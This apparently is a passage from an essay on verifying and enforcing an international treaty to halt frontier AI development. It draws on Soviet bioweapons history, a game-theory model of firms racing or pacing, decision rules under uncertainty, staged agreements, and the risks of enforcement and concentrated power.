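Safeguards against hidden data centres are much stronger than those available for germ weapons. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and a large data centre uses a lot of electricity, whereas a plant that makes anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Monitoring large equipment also has useful precedents. International inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to on-site inspections in their 1991 nuclear arms treaty.

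Secret research is harder to detect, and in this respect AI is more like biology. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to track. But a project can hide its purpose from its own staff. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet virus institute Vector employed 4,200 people, of whom 30 had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Others were told they were doing civilian or defensive work. Many probably guessed the truth, but no senior insider defected until 1989. A project that used AI systems for most of its research would need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

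Inspections can also fail because the inspected country obstructs them. From late 1993 Russia kept Western experts out of its military laboratories by insisting that everyone first agree on definitions and procedures, and by demanding access to American military medical laboratories overseas in return. The AI draft settles many such details in advance, but surprise inspections need approval from a council that acts by consensus and at first consists only of the United States and China. Unless the detailed inspection rules make an exception, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

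Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but warned that delay would weaken it. If algorithms have kept improving at the rate they cite, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would now produce a model about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then. DeepSeek-V3, one of their examples of a model near the 2025 frontier, was trained with that amount. Negotiators starting today would probably need a lower limit, which would bring more chips and more ordinary research under inspection.

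### When rivals would hold back anyway

A treaty needs less policing if its members prefer to comply. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's AI does not get ahead of safety research. Once it does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Pacing means advancing at speed g, level with safety research, which is slower than a race but faster than a pause.

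A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. The hazard rate, λ, measures how quickly disaster tends to arrive while AI is ahead of safety. In the simplest version λ is constant, and the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can each last, because neither firm gains by changing course alone.
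- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but a plan to race whatever happens cannot.

The lower cut-off comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. Racing together speeds up each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If λ is smaller than that, both firms prefer racing together. The upper cut-off applies to a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. That firm gives up (1 − g)α of growth and still suffers from the rival's progress, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger is greater.

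Fudenberg and Koh set α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5 in one of their examples, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. One period, the model's unit of time, is long enough for a racing firm's profits to grow about sevenfold if its rival stands still. The cut-offs correspond to a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster per period of racing. Firms in the model tolerate such high risks because they count only their own lost profits. Any concern for the rest of humanity would make pacing easier, as would faster safety research. If g rose to 0.9, the cut-offs would fall to about 10% and 18%.

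The firms may not reach pacing even when it can last, because AI that is already ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause. If AI is far enough ahead, the leader does better by continuing to race than by waiting for safety research to catch up.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees what its rival has built only after a delay of L, when the rival deploys it. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. Whatever the delay, firms cannot sustain pacing below the lower cut-off and can sustain it at or above the upper one. Between the cut-offs, whether they can sustain it depends on how quickly cheating comes to light. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with the numbers above, firms facing a 59% chance of disaster per period can sustain pacing with a delay of up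 to about 0.6 periods. At a 45% chance, the limit falls to less than a tenth of a period. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

Both firms in the model know λ and g, but governments don't know these values for AI. If the firms knew only that λ was between 0.3 and 1.2, any of the three cases would be possible. Under maxmin expected utility, they would act as if λ were 1.2, because only racing exposes them to disaster. Pacing could then last. But this holds only if they know where safety research stands. If they might misjudge it, pacing could end in disaster too.

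The model also assumes that a cheat's progress always becomes visible after a fixed time. Nothing guaranteed that in the Soviet case.

### How good inspections would have to be

In the standard example, suppose inspections cut the highest admitted chance that settlement ends in catastrophe, q, from 20% to 10%. Under maxmin expected utility, the value of settlement then rises from 64 to 72, above racing's 70. Settlement ranks above racing whenever the highest q is below 12.5%.

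Maximin still ties the options at 0, and the protective criterion may also tie them. Inspectors can make it rare for a cheat's project to end in catastrophe where an open race would have been safe, but neither rule depends on how rare an outcome is. The unanimity rule still doesn't rank the options, because settlement is now worth 72 to 76 and racing 70 to 95. Even an unbreakable settlement would be worth only 80, so inspections alone could never satisfy that rule.

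To find how many cheats inspectors would have to stop, we can write q as the product of three probabilities: that the rival cheats, that nobody stops it in time, and that the secret project then ends in catastrophe. Suppose the last is at most 40%. If the rival is at most 50% likely to cheat, q can reach 20% without inspections, and inspectors would have to stop at least 37.5% of cheats to bring it down to 12.5%. If the rival is certain to cheat, as the Soviet Union was, q can reach 40% without inspections, and they would have to stop about 69%.

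Inspections could therefore change the government's decision even if they missed some cheating. But under maxmin expected utility, the government must use the lowest inspection success rate it takes seriously, which may be low because nobody has yet inspected compliance with an AI treaty.

Inspections may also deter some countries from cheating. In 1986 the Politburo expected a planned chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable for destroying its germ stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, according to the Maryland slides. The military delayed, and advanced research continued. This fits the pattern in the AI draft, where large equipment is easier to control than research.

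Inspections have drawbacks too. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and hurt industry. If the highest q is 10%, an honoured settlement has to be worth at least 77.8 to match racing. If stricter rules cut its value from 80 to 76, settlement would score 68.4 and racing would again score higher.

### Agreeing in stages

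Governments have options between a full treaty and an unrestricted race. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They note that arms control has usually developed this way, and that countries could take the early steps before they have the political will for a halt.

A first stage could test whether inspections work. Suppose that for a year two rivals keep developing AI but declare their chips and admit inspectors. If the inspections go well, the highest q drops to 5% and settlement is worth 76. If they go badly, the highest q rises to 30%, settlement is worth 56, and the government goes back to racing, which is worth 70. Suppose also that running the trial lowers the payoff by one point.

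Under maxmin expected utility, the trial is worth 69 + 6s, where s is the lowest chance of success that the government takes seriously. The trial is better than racing without one if s is above one in six. But if the government cannot rule out that the trial is bound to fail, s is 0, and under the rule it should race at once, without gathering the evidence that might have changed its mind.

The calculation also assumes that the extra year of development is safe. If someone might build superintelligence during that year, the trial carries part of the risk of racing. Countries could also use the year to buy more chips and build secret facilities. The situation would worsen less during the year if the first stage at least froze the largest training runs.

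Making an agreement easier to leave can also make it easier to break. The AI draft lets countries keep their chips under supervision, so a country that discovered cheating could return to racing fairly quickly. But a cheat could seize its own supervised chips and start just as quickly. If everyone destroyed their chips and chip factories, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene, but an honest country would have no quick way back either. Keeping the chips makes more sense if the main worry is a rival that other countries fail to stop, while destroying them makes more sense if the main worry is a sudden breakout.

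### Dangers from enforcement

Enforcing a treaty strictly enough to stop a cheat might also start a war. Scher and colleagues compare the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, and their draft provides for action against a member that keeps breaking the rules. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could escalate, and the attackers might be wrong about what was inside, as Western governments were about the Soviet programme. Their intelligence agencies missed most of it, while the Reagan administration accused Moscow over fungal poisons that, according to the Maryland slides, the programme never produced.

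In the standard example, with the highest q at 10%, settlement loses its lead if enforcement adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Three extra points would lower settlement's value to 69.6. But a race could also lead to war if one country feared that its rival's AI was about to make nuclear deterrence useless. If that possibility added the same three points to the highest risk of racing, racing would fall to 67 and settlement would keep its lead. So the objection favours racing only if enforcing a treaty is more likely to cause a catastrophic war than competing without one.

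The treaty's members could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on what counts as a violation, and by cutting power to a site or sealing its chips before considering force. These steps are slower than force and give anyone who is actually cheating more time, so they work best when inspectors catch a project early.

Enforcement also concentrates power. Two governments would control the council, countries outside the treaty could not own large numbers of AI chips, and officials would track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow mandates, transparency and shared control as safeguards. They argue that a race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

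That is a fair answer while the halt lasts, since control over chips gives a government much less power than control over a superintelligence would. It is a weaker answer for the period after the halt. One condition they suggest for ending the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. They fear the power that a race would give to a few people, but whoever ran this project could end up with the same power. A settlement would therefore need rules for sharing control of the project before the halt ended.
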